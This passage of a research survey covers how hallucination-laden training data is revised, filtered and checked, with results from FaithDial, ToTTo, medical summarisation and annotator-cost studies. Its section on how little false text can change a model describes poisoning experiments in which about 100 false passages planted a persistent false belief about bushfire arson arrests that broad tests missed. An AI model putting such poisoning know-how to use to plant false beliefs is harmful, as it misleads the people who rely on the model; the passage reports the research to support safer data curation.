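Revising an unfaithful reply, unlike filtering it out, provides both a faithful and an unfaithful reply to much the same question. Dziri and colleagues used these replies to train FaithCritic, a program that judges whether an extract supports a reply. The training data were 14,000 original replies containing hallucinations and 20,000 faithful replies, some original and some edited.

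FaithCritic correctly judged 86.5% of the replies held back for testing. On BEGIN, a separate collection of replies written by language models, it correctly judged 71.6%, compared with 61.1% for the best alternative, which was trained on a general collection of sentence pairs. Training on the corrections helped, but FaithCritic still misjudged more than a quarter of the BEGIN replies, so it can't replace a human reviewer.

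FaithCritic can also be too lenient on models trained on FaithDial, the dataset it came from. It flagged 46.5% of replies from the T5 model trained on the original conversations and only 4.3% from the one trained on FaithDial, a fall of about 90%. Human judges found a fall of only 58%, from 55.8% to 23.2%. This is probably because FaithDial's annotators wrote most of the faithful replies FaithCritic was trained on, so a model that imitates their style may pass even when its facts are wrong.

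Other researchers have since used FaithDial mainly to build and test checkers. *HuDEx* (2025) trained a hallucination detector partly on 18,357 of its examples, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) included it in a study of how well automatic measures detect hallucination. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026) used FaithDial's conversations in one test of a method meant to reduce hallucinations by adjusting a trained model's internal numbers without retraining it.

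Lewis and colleagues found that even a strong model checks poorly if the task is too loosely defined. When they asked GPT-5 for a single verdict on each reply, it matched FaithDial's labels 64.7% of the time. When their software made it split each reply into claims and check them one by one, it matched 79.5% of the time. Wrong labels may explain part of the remaining disagreement. On the 227 replies that the students had reassessed, GPT-5 matched the new labels 92.5% of the time, though a checker that called every reply unverifiable would have matched 83.3% of the time.

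### Why both teams revised instead of filtering

Filtering would have left very little of either dataset. In ToTTo, deletion changed 85.3% of sentences, so discarding every sentence with an unsupported phrase would have left roughly 19,000 of the 131,849 pairs in which the table supported something.

Filtering would have done even more damage to the conversations. They average between four and five wizard replies, of which about one in five was faithful. If faithful replies were spread at random, only about five of the 5,649 conversations would have had no faulty reply. Some wizards were surely more careful than others, so the real number would be higher, but still small. Removing only the faulty replies would leave seekers responding to lines that no longer exist.

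Dziri and colleagues chose Wizard of Wikipedia partly because annotators would have to write fewer replies from scratch. In an earlier sample, 42.3% of its replies mixed supported and unsupported content, and only 19.7% had nothing worth keeping, compared with 46.8% in TopicalChat and 61.4% in CMU-DoG.

A medical study compared the two approaches, with software doing the editing. Adams and colleagues, in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), trained models to summarise hospital stays from patients' notes. Their training examples came from doctors' summaries, in which 40% of the medical terms didn't appear in the notes. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, explains that filtering was a poor fit because almost every summary had some unsupported content. The table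 compares the original summaries, the filter that left the fewest unsupported terms, and the version of revision that the researchers also showed to a clinician.

| Training summaries | Unsupported medical terms in output | Supported terms from the doctor's summary included | Clinician's rating for consistency with the notes (out of 5) | Clinician's rating for coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
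| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Filtered | 18.4% | 46.9% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Revised | 5.6% | 57.1% | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Filtering halved the share of unsupported terms but slightly reduced how much useful information the model included. Revision improved both measures. However, the clinician, who reviewed only ten summaries of each kind, found a much smaller difference in consistency. The automatic count of unsupported terms probably favours revision, because the researchers used the same kind of count to decide which sentences to revise.

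Filtering is better than rewriting when most examples are already clean, because rewriting the few bad ones would take much more work and add little. Adams and colleagues cite earlier work in which a filter for unsupported names kept 99% of one collection of news summaries and 92% of another. ToTTo used both methods, discarding about 60,000 training pairs in which the table supported none of the text and revising the others.

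### What revision costs

Both teams also decided against having annotators write every text from scratch. Parikh and colleagues argue that such texts tend to resemble one another in structure and style, while revised Wikipedia sentences keep some of the variety of their original authors. Dziri and colleagues add that correcting a reply is faster than writing one.

Revision still loses some variety. ToTTo's annotators could only delete phrases, replace one unclear phrase and repair the grammar, so their sentences became plainer as well as shorter. One original sentence gave a place's population (17,219) and its age structure, and the final version gives only the population. A model trained on such sentences has few examples of how to explain why a number matters.

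FaithDial's annotators had more freedom, and their replies combined facts with questions and acknowledgements more often than the faithful originals had. But ten people rewrote more than 21,000 replies, so their habits recur. The edited surfing reply introduces its fact with "did you know", and so does a reply about the colour green from a model trained on FaithDial. The ban on copying also adds a risk, because any paraphrase can change the meaning. The edited surfing reply changes it slightly by having a wave send the surfer "close to the shore", where the extract explains that a wave usually carries the surfer towards the shore.

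A correction can also disturb the text around it. FaithDial's annotators had to adjust 7,172 of the seeker's lines, presumably in nearly every case because the line no longer fitted a new reply. Adams and colleagues' software revised each sentence without regard to its place in the summary, which may be why the clinician rated the revised version lowest for coherence. An annotator who revises a long text therefore has to reread all of it, while one who only filters out bad texts can stop at the first serious error.

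### Why faithfulness is easier to curate than truth

The annotators of both datasets could finish checking a text because they only had to compare it with a given extract or table. A FaithDial extract averages 27 tokens, about the length of one sentence. A typical ToTTo table has 87 cells, but a typical sentence depends on only three of them. Annotators could remove any claim that wasn't in the source without finding out whether it was true. Wang and colleagues' annotators had to judge whether chatbots' claims were true, so they often had to keep searching for evidence.

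Checking whether open-ended text is true also requires annotators to judge sources. Lewis and colleagues limited their study to replies with a given document because otherwise they would have had to compare each claim with every possible source and decide which ones to trust. Two careful annotators can reach opposite verdicts on the same claim if they trust different websites, but they have less to disagree about if they are both given the same table.

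Annotators still need judgement when they check a sentence against a table. In a sample of 100 ToTTo sentences, 21% required reasoning and 12% required background knowledge. One sentence mentions the eleven seasons played by the American footballer Roger Craig, which an annotator can confirm only by counting the table's rows and recognising that each stands for a season.

Faithfulness labels also stay valid longer than truth labels, which can become wrong when the facts change. The extract stays in the dataset beside the reply, so anyone can repeat the check years later, as Lewis and colleagues' students did.

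Checking text only against its source is easier, but it leaves the source's own mistakes in place, like the wrong date in the town's leaflet. HalluLens describes a test called FaithEval that gives models sources that contradict common knowledge. Models often answer from common knowledge instead, which the test counts as an error. That scoring suits a hospital that wants summaries of its own records, but not a reader who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened and wants the true date.

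## Experiments that change the training data and retrain

The FaithDial team trained the same model on the original conversations and on the corrected ones. Training on the corrected conversations more than halved the model's hallucination rate. Other researchers have used this design to test cheaper ways of cleaning data and to find out whether accurate examples can do harm.

### What the comparison isolates

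If two copies of a model start out identical and receive the same amount of training, a consistent difference in their errors must come from the data. But the datasets may differ in more than accuracy, because filtering leaves fewer examples and revision changes their length and style. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Researchers therefore need several runs to tell a small effect from chance.

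The right comparison for a retrained model is often a second retrained model, not the original. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B extra training on text containing a false fact about the spleen. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 8.0 points. A copy trained on matching text with the true fact lost 7.8 points, so the extra training itself caused nearly all of the drop.

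Most of these experiments change only the fine-tuning examples, because training a large model from scratch twice is very expensive. They are therefore weak evidence about the effects of cleaning a pretraining corpus.

### Cleaning that changed the source

An early test used the E2E dataset, which pairs short records about restaurants with descriptions that crowdworkers wrote from them. A record might list a coffee shop's name, food, price range, rating and area. Up to 40% of the descriptions omitted or added information. One description put a riverside coffee shop called Cotto in the city centre and didn't mention its prices.

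In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) kept that description and changed the record, moving Cotto to the city centre and deleting its price range. FaithDial's annotators would have rewritten the description instead. Software made all the changes by matching text patterns that the researchers had tuned on 500 examples. People only checked the results, and found that 39 of a random sample of 200 cleaned examples were still not completely right.

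Even this imperfect cleaning nearly eliminated the errors of a system called TGen. Dušek and colleagues counted the items that each description added, omitted or got wrong, and divided by the number of items in the record. The error rate was 4.27% after training on the original data and 0.12% after training on the cleaned data. Most of the errors were omissions. When the training descriptions often omit a price that is in the record, the model learns to sometimes omit it too. Correcting only the records with omitted items lowered the error rate to 0.53%, while correcting only those with added items lowered it to 3.09%.

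The 97% is a best case. On a cleaned test set, which had more varied records, the error rate fell by 79%, from 4.05% to 0.87%. Another system, SC-LSTM, hardly improved. The same software cleaned the data and counted the errors, so it could have missed the same mistakes both times. A manual check of 100 of TGen's descriptions suggests that it didn't miss many, since the researchers found 22 omissions before cleaning and none after.

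Changing the source is easy when it is a list of a few items, but writing a convincing passage of hospital notes to match every unsupported phrase in a doctor's summary would be much harder.

### Models that make more errors than their data

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, used three models and three collections of conversations to test whether models only copy the errors in their training data. If so, a model's error rate would be about the same as that of its data. The collections included Wizard of Wikipedia, the source of FaithDial. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each collection and 200 from each model trained on it. The table gives the share of replies that contained a hallucination.

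| Who or what wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT2, the most ordinary of the three models, hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people whose replies it was trained on. Dziri and colleagues suggest that hallucination is easier to learn than faithfulness. About half of the human hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A remark such as "I love that band" suits almost any conversation about music, but a faithful reply needs the right details from a particular extract.

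The models may amplify hallucinations less than the table suggests. When crowdworkers judged 4,000 of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, they found hallucinations in 74.4%, not 62.0%. Compared with that figure, GPT2 added only about seven points and DoHA added none. CTRL, designed to favour supported statements, hallucinated much less on this collection. However, 42% of its replies were unhelpful, mostly because it copied large parts of the extract whether or not they suited the conversation.

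This study compared models with their training data but didn't retrain them on cleaned data, so it couldn't measure how many errors cleaning would prevent. The FaithDial experiment later measured this.

### Hand-cleaned examples for stronger models

Stronger models seem less prone to amplification. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied the summaries that doctors write for patients leaving hospital. Two medical students near the end of their training compared 100 summaries with a section of each patient's notes and marked 286 unsupported statements. Many of these statements were probably true, since a doctor may know things that the section leaves out.

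The researchers then removed or replaced these statements by hand. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on either the original or the cleaned summaries. They guided GPT-4 with five examples in the prompt instead of retraining it. The students counted errors in 20 new summaries of each kind.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 |
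| Llama 2, 100 cleaned summaries | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned summaries | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Llama 2's summaries had slightly fewer hallucinations than the doctors' summaries it was trained on, and GPT-4's had far fewer. Cleaning the training data cut Llama 2's hallucination rate by 40% without making it leave out more key facts, but chance could account for much of that drop because there were only 20 summaries of each kind and the counts varied widely. The difference between the models is clearer than the effect of cleaning. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, so a hospital using Llama 2 would have gained more from switching to GPT-4 than from cleaning its data.

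A later experiment found almost no benefit from hand-cleaning. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, had Llama-3-8B answer 534 questions about a Samsung television, using passages from the manual. They then fine-tuned three copies of the same model, one on the uncleaned answers, one on answers corrected by hand, and one on answers corrected by GPT-4o. On 50 test questions, the manual supported 88.0%, 88.1% and 89.7% of the claims in the three models' answers, respectively. It supported 90.8% of the claims made by Llama-3 without fine-tuning.

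There was probably too little to correct. If the untuned model's training answers were about as accurate as its test answers, roughly 90% of their claims were already right. In Wizard of Wikipedia, where correction had a large effect, about 70% of replies contained a hallucination. The tasks and models differ, but it makes sense that cleaning helps most when the data contain many errors.

Training on different examples worked better than cleaning the existing ones. Lewis and colleagues had Llama-3 write new questions and answers from the manual, had GPT-4o correct them, and added 100 examples where the right response was to admit not knowing. The model trained on this set reached 94.6%. Human judges found no fault with 91 out of 100 of its answers, compared with 75 for the untuned model.

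### Extending a few human judgements to a whole dataset

When a dataset is too large for people to mark every unsupported word, they can mark some and train software to find the rest. Goyal and Durrett (2021) tried this in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, using XSum, a dataset that treats the first sentence of a BBC article as a summary of the rest. That sentence often contains details missing from the rest of the article, and earlier researchers had found unsupported content in about 75% of these summaries.

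Goyal and Durrett took 2,000 summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words and used them to train a detector. The detector then searched 50,000 training examples. Instead of deleting the words it flagged, the researchers left them out of the calculation that adjusts the model:

training score = Σ Mᵢ log p(wordᵢ | article, earlier words)

Here Mᵢ is 1 for a supported word and 0 for a flagged one. A flagged word stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. This filters individual words, so the model can still learn from the rest of the example.

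The share of generated summaries in which the detector found an error fell from 74.0% to 61.4%. This probably overstates the improvement, because the detector was also used in training the model. When seven people rated each of 50 summaries, the average share who found a summary factual also rose, from 37.4% to 46.5%. In a test, the detector found 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. The model had also learned from the uncleaned XSum data before the experiment, which may have limited the gain.

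The detector trained on human marks scored 78.7% on XSum, where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained on tens of thousands of artificial errors, such as swapped names, scored only 51% to 54%. When a detector learned only whether each summary contained an error, and not where, it scored at most 70.9%. But the best detector scored only 55.9% on another collection of news summaries, so people may have to mark new examples for each kind of text.

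Software can also filter training data without human annotations, though more crudely. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) describes a filter that finds entities, such as names, that don't appear in the source. Deleting only the sentences that contained them reduced hallucination by 26.8% on CNN news summaries, which have several sentences each. On XSum, where each summary is a single sentence, deleting whole examples reduced it by 3.3%.

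Another way to extend human judgements is a proxy model, a small program that learns from a few judgements and predicts the rest. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) used proxy models on data for classification, in which a model sorts texts into categories. The researchers had GPT-3 write short texts to fit given labels, such as a positive film review or a sad tweet, for eight classification tasks. Settings that made the texts more varied also produced more texts that didn't match their labels. The researchers compared two remedies, correcting wrong labels and removing out-of-scope texts (those that were off-topic or impossible to label).

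To replace labels, they checked 90, 180 or 270 texts in each set of several thousand and trained a proxy model for each label. Each label then received a score:

final score = 0.3 × original label + 0.7 × proxy's confidence

The original label counts as 1 if GPT-3 was asked to write that kind of text and 0 otherwise. Each text took the label with the highest score. With the most varied texts, checking 180 was enough for the resulting classifiers to do better than GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. Correcting every label without a proxy raised their accuracy by 14.4 percentage points.

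Removing out-of-scope texts brought no consistent gain, but this was a poor test of filtering because there were few to remove. In seven of the eight tasks, fewer than 4% of the texts were out of scope, and Chung and colleagues tried the filter only on the four tasks with the most out-of-scope texts. The proxy models that flagged these texts were 95% to 100% accurate, but in three of those four tasks, a program that never flagged anything would have been at least 96% accurate.

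The results may not carry over to writing, because correcting a sentence requires finding out what is true and rewording it, whereas correcting a label only requires choosing from a short list. The researchers also used the most accurate model available for each task in place of human label checkers, so the experiment doesn't include tired or inconsistent annotators.

### True facts that make a model less accurate

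In all these experiments, researchers try to remove errors from training data. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that accurate examples can also cause errors if they contain facts the model hasn't already learned.

The researchers first had to establish what their model, a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, knew. For each of thousands of questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, they collected 170 answers by varying the prompt and adding some randomness. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They grouped the known facts by how often the model's most likely answer was right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on equal numbers of facts from each group and tested them on other facts.

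| Facts used for training | Accuracy, training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Only a random variation ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The most worrying results are in the last column, which covers facts the model always got right before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through true but unfamiliar facts, the model got 44% of the facts it had known wrong.

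The damage came only as the model learned the new facts, which it did slowly. Across datasets with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted accuracy fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Accuracy would be about 44% after learning a dataset of only known facts and about 29% after learning one of only unknown facts.

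Gekhman and colleagues propose that such examples teach a model to answer without relying on what it knows, because the training rewards it for giving answers it has no basis for. Consistent with this, accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related earlier work in which a model that had learned new facts became more likely to produce the new answers where they were irrelevant.

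Gekhman and colleagues tested three remedies. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Filtering out the unknown facts also worked and barely reduced accuracy. The third remedy was replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown and training stopped early, the model trained this way answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Overall, it answered 36% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% without the replacement.

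Filtering can also be too strict. Training only on facts the model always got right made it worse at recalling less certain ones. As the table shows, the best training facts were those the model got right only some of the time.

These results all came from one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in two Qwen models and a Llama model. Their experiments point to a different cause, however. They taught a model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so both should have taught it the habit of answering without knowledge. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than four with the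 codes.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is interference. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so an adjustment that links Bergadena with Greece also slightly strengthens the link between Milan and Greece. Enough of these adjustments can displace the right answer. The more a set of invented names resembled real ones inside the model, the more real facts the model lost.

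This explanation suggests a remedy that doesn't require filtering. The researchers saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions as training continued. The loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. If a developer doesn't want the model to learn new facts, adjusting only its attention layers also prevents most of the loss. Both methods helped on a general set of 15,000 instructions and answers, though only in a small model.

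An annotator can't detect this problem by fact-checking the examples, because the unfamiliar facts that harmed the model in the PaLM 2 experiments were true. A dataset that suits one model may also harm another that knows less. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account with Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. The risk from unfamiliar facts adds to the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues proved for base models, because it affects facts the model had already learned.

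Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to add knowledge. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on specialist material correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data but recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names.

### How little false text can change a model

No filter catches every false statement, so it matters how much harm the remaining ones do. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

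The researchers gave a Qwen3.5 model extra training on 256,000 tokens of text, including 100 short passages from the posts that made up 1.76% of the total. Other copies of the model received corrected versions of the posts or neutral text in the same positions. The researchers trained three copies of each kind and gave each copy 12 prompts, such as a request for a public briefing on the fires.

The models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 false answers were responses to those prompts. The three copies trained on the false posts gave five, two and eight such answers, so the exact rate is uncertain.

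When the researchers corrected the number in the posts to 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests, models still learned to say that police had arrested people for arson. An annotator who corrects only the number could therefore leave in the more persistent part of the error.

It is unclear how far the result applies to pretraining, which Tian and Rizoiu didn't test. The model was trained on these posts only briefly, at the end, whereas in a pretraining corpus of trillions of words the same 100 passages would be a tiny share, perhaps outnumbered by accurate reports. Still, the experiment suggests that a filtered corpus's average error rate is a poor guide to safety on any one subject. If 100 false passages about a drug remained among a million examples, a random check of 300 examples would miss all of them 97% of the time. Annotators would have a better chance of finding them if they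 searched for the drug by name.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either. A broad test can miss a false fact almost entirely, as the spleen experiment shows, and even a direct question can mislead. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. One small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 picks that switched from the true capital to the false one. Further training on the true facts restored the direct answers but did not fully repair the picks, which is a reason to remove false text before training instead of correcting the model afterwards.

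## What annotators cost and how reliable they are

Annotators have to identify false posts and unfaithful summaries before anyone can delete or rewrite them. Developers pay for this work by the hour or by the text, and published prices range from about ten cents to $7.50 per claim.

### The price of one check

The earliest of the studies that published prices is Thomson and Reiter's *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), which asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark every factual error in machine-written basketball reports. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had freelancers compare machine-written biographies with Wikipedia, one fact at a time. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), freelancers did a similar job on paragraphs from three models, including ChatGPT. Mishra and colleagues paid students to mark errors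 in chatbots' answers. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired a Japanese annotation company to check chatbots' answers to questions about misleading claims on social media.

| Study | Year | What one check covered | Price | Price per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | 2020 | A 289-word report, three checkers | $29 | Not given |
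| Min and colleagues | 2023 | A biography of 26 to 41 facts, usually one checker | $4 | 10 to 15 cents |
| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* | 2024 | A paragraph of 21 facts, usually one checker | $2 | 10 cents |
| Mishra and colleagues | 2024 | A chatbot's answer, one checker | $3.50 | Not given |
| Niwa and colleagues | 2026 | An answer of 11 claims, three checkers | $85 | $7.50 |

The cheap checks were quick. The checkers in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* spent three to five minutes on each paragraph, or about 11 seconds per fact. That may be enough to find a birthplace on someone's Wikipedia page, but not to weigh conflicting evidence. Niwa and colleagues' checkers spent three minutes on each claim. They read up to ten web pages that software had already fetched and copied out the passage supporting each verdict.

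Hourly rates varied less. For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) paid 25 experienced editors an average of $20 an hour to correct chatbots' answers and check facts where necessary. Two lead editors then reviewed every submission. Krishna and colleagues paid about $25 an hour to the two proofreaders who judged GenAudit's suggested corrections. The Japanese company charged about $50 an hour in 2026, though some of that presumably went to management rather than wages.

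Finding and training reliable people costs extra. Mishra and colleagues gave annotators a 45-minute individual training session before ten hours of work. Thomson and Reiter required workers to find at least 70% of the known errors in a sample report. Of the 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but did none of the main work, so the remaining three did all of it. One of the researchers then spent about half an hour per report merging the three sets of marks, and the $29 doesn't include that time.

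Those reports contained about 20 errors each, so finding one error cost roughly $1.45. If a better model made only one error per report, the three workers would still have to read everything, and that error would cost $29 to find.

### Checking 100,000 answers

Suppose a developer wants to check 100,000 answers before training a model on them, and each answer contains 20 claims. At three minutes per claim and $50 an hour, checking all two million claims once would take 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, and cost $5 million. Checking everything twice would cost $10 million. If the two checkers disagreed on a tenth of the claims and a third person settled those, the total would rise to $10.5 million.

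The second check costs more per error found than the first. If 5% of the claims are false and each checker finds two thirds of the errors, the first check finds about 67,000 errors at $75 each. A second, independent check finds two thirds of the rest, about 22,000, at $225 each. If half the errors are hard to spot, as in the earlier example with two editors, the second check finds only about 11,000, at $450 each.

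At the price in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, checking every claim once would cost about $190,000 instead of $5 million. But that method would work only for claims that an annotator can settle by quickly checking an obvious source.

### What automated checking costs

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built SAFE, an automated fact-checker that combines a language model with Google searches. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as human checkers. If human checkers cost $4 per answer, as Min and colleagues paid, SAFE would check the 100,000 answers for about $20,000.

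SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. The agreement rate doesn't show which was right when they differed. The researchers themselves judged a sample of 100 disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If that sample was typical and every shared verdict was correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most about 79%.

That comparison should be treated with caution, because the judges had built SAFE and used the whole web, while the annotators, whose verdicts came from Min and colleagues' study, had to rely on Wikipedia. An annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support a true fact could therefore be judged wrong. The AI researcher Gary Marcus also objected to the paper's description of SAFE as "superhuman", because it might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

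Newer models still disagree with professional checkers quite often. Niwa and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each claim with text from the page a checker had used. The models matched the final human verdict on 74% and 75% of claims, but on 71% and 67% of the claims that directly answered the user's question, which matter most. Wrong human verdicts probably explain only a small part of the gap. When two more annotators judged 50 of the claims using the quoted passages, they agreed with each other and with the original verdict on 94%.

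Four smaller models did much worse when also given the question and the full answer. One of them, LLM-jp-4, accepted 54% of claims when given each claim with only the evidence and date, but 93% when also given the rest of the answer, despite instructions to judge the claim alone. Hiding the surrounding answer is therefore an easy precaution with such models.

Models seem to do better when they only have to decide whether a given source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini-3 Flash flagged all 46 and GPT-5.2 flagged 45, with few false alarms. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the other annotator and flagged 12 claims that this annotator had accepted, probably because it treated overstated claims as unsupported.

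### Annotators who disagree about support

Two careful annotators can give different verdicts on the same claim. ToTTo's annotators reached a kappa of 0.856, but agreement is usually lower when the task is less tightly defined. Krishna and colleagues' two proofreaders reached 0.63 on which words in a summary were wrong and 0.59 on whether a source sentence was useful evidence. Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type of error.

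Annotator agreement was 88% to 96% in Min and colleagues' study, which paid $4 per text, and 74% to 85% in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, which paid $2. The texts came from partly different models, so pay may not explain the gap. Marking the exact location of an error is harder. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries, but the overlap between their marks scored no higher than 0.38, where 1 means identical marks.

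Thomson and Reiter describe where such disagreements come from. Some people think a basketball team's "frontcourt" has three players and others think it has two, so they disagree about whether the frontcourt "did most of the damage". Other sentences have more than one possible correction. If a report gives Lou Williams the 30 points and six rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, one annotator may mark two wrong numbers and another may mark one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the correction that marked the fewest errors, but this doesn't help when two corrections mark the same number.

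Often, though, one annotator has missed an error. For 117 of the 418 errors in the basketball reports, one of the three workers had marked nothing, and Thomson and Reiter concluded that most of these were oversights. If the workers missed errors independently, each missed about 11% of them, and a majority vote missed about 4%. These workers did far better than the doctors who edited replies to patients, but they had passed a test, knew they were looking for errors and had about 20 to find in each report.

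Strict rules reduce disagreement between annotators, but they also affect how claims are labelled. Niwa and colleagues limited the evidence to 1,397 approved web domains and fixed the date on which each claim had to be true. If one checker found support and the other two found too little information, the claim counted as supported, because the first checker had found a passage that supported it. A claim that an agency had not announced something also counted as supported if none of the fetched pages mentioned an announcement. These rules are reasonable, but a team with different rules could turn the same judgements into different training data.

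*Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that people's verdicts on whole summaries don't reliably match how well their individual sentences are supported. A developer who filters by whole-text ratings may therefore keep a text with one false sentence among several good ones.

### Annotators who lack the expertise

Annotators who all lack the same knowledge can agree with each other and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that annotators without a background in fields such as genetics or astronomy struggled even to search for the right evidence. Thomson and Reiter advise against using Mechanical Turk workers for specialised subjects such as medicine.

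Hiring specialists doesn't fully solve the problem. Specialists from many fields wrote the questions and answers for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, checked the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. It used an AI system to search the literature and had human experts review a sample. FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of these answers conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence.

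One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that physicists had made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting milliseconds, and that it probably wouldn't be a gas.

FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which didn't require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also wanted questions that leading models got wrong, which may have contributed. If the official answer is false, a model that gives the true one appears to fail, so the question looks suitably hard. Any developer who collects examples where a model and an annotator disagree will also collect some of the annotator's mistakes.

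The organisers replied with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They argued that this was in line with other expert-level tests and set up a process for revising the questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviews covered different questions and an expert who disagrees with an answer may be wrong. Even the lower figure is high for a test whose questions came from specialists and passed expert review.

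### Annotators who use language models

Annotators paid for their own judgement may use a chatbot instead. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to shorten summaries of medical research. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text, and trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from people's. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

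Veselovsky and other colleagues later found that about 30% of workers used a model on a similar task when nobody told them whether they could. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. In a 2025 study, Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants on an online research platform admitted using a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. All these tasks involved writing, and people who only have to click "supported" or "not supported" have less reason to use a chatbot.

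When annotators do rely on chatbots, there is less reason to pay for a second check. If two annotators paste a claim into the same chatbot, they will probably make the same mistake, and the developer in the earlier example will have spent $10 million on verdicts that software could have produced for a tiny fraction of the price. Detection software offers limited help. Artemova and colleagues found that detectors tended to miss chatbots' answers once experienced editors had revised them, although the editors had changed about 70% of the text on average. Requiring a web address and a quoted passage for each verdict, as Niwa and colleagues did, at least gives the developer something to verify.

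### How human ratings train a chatbot

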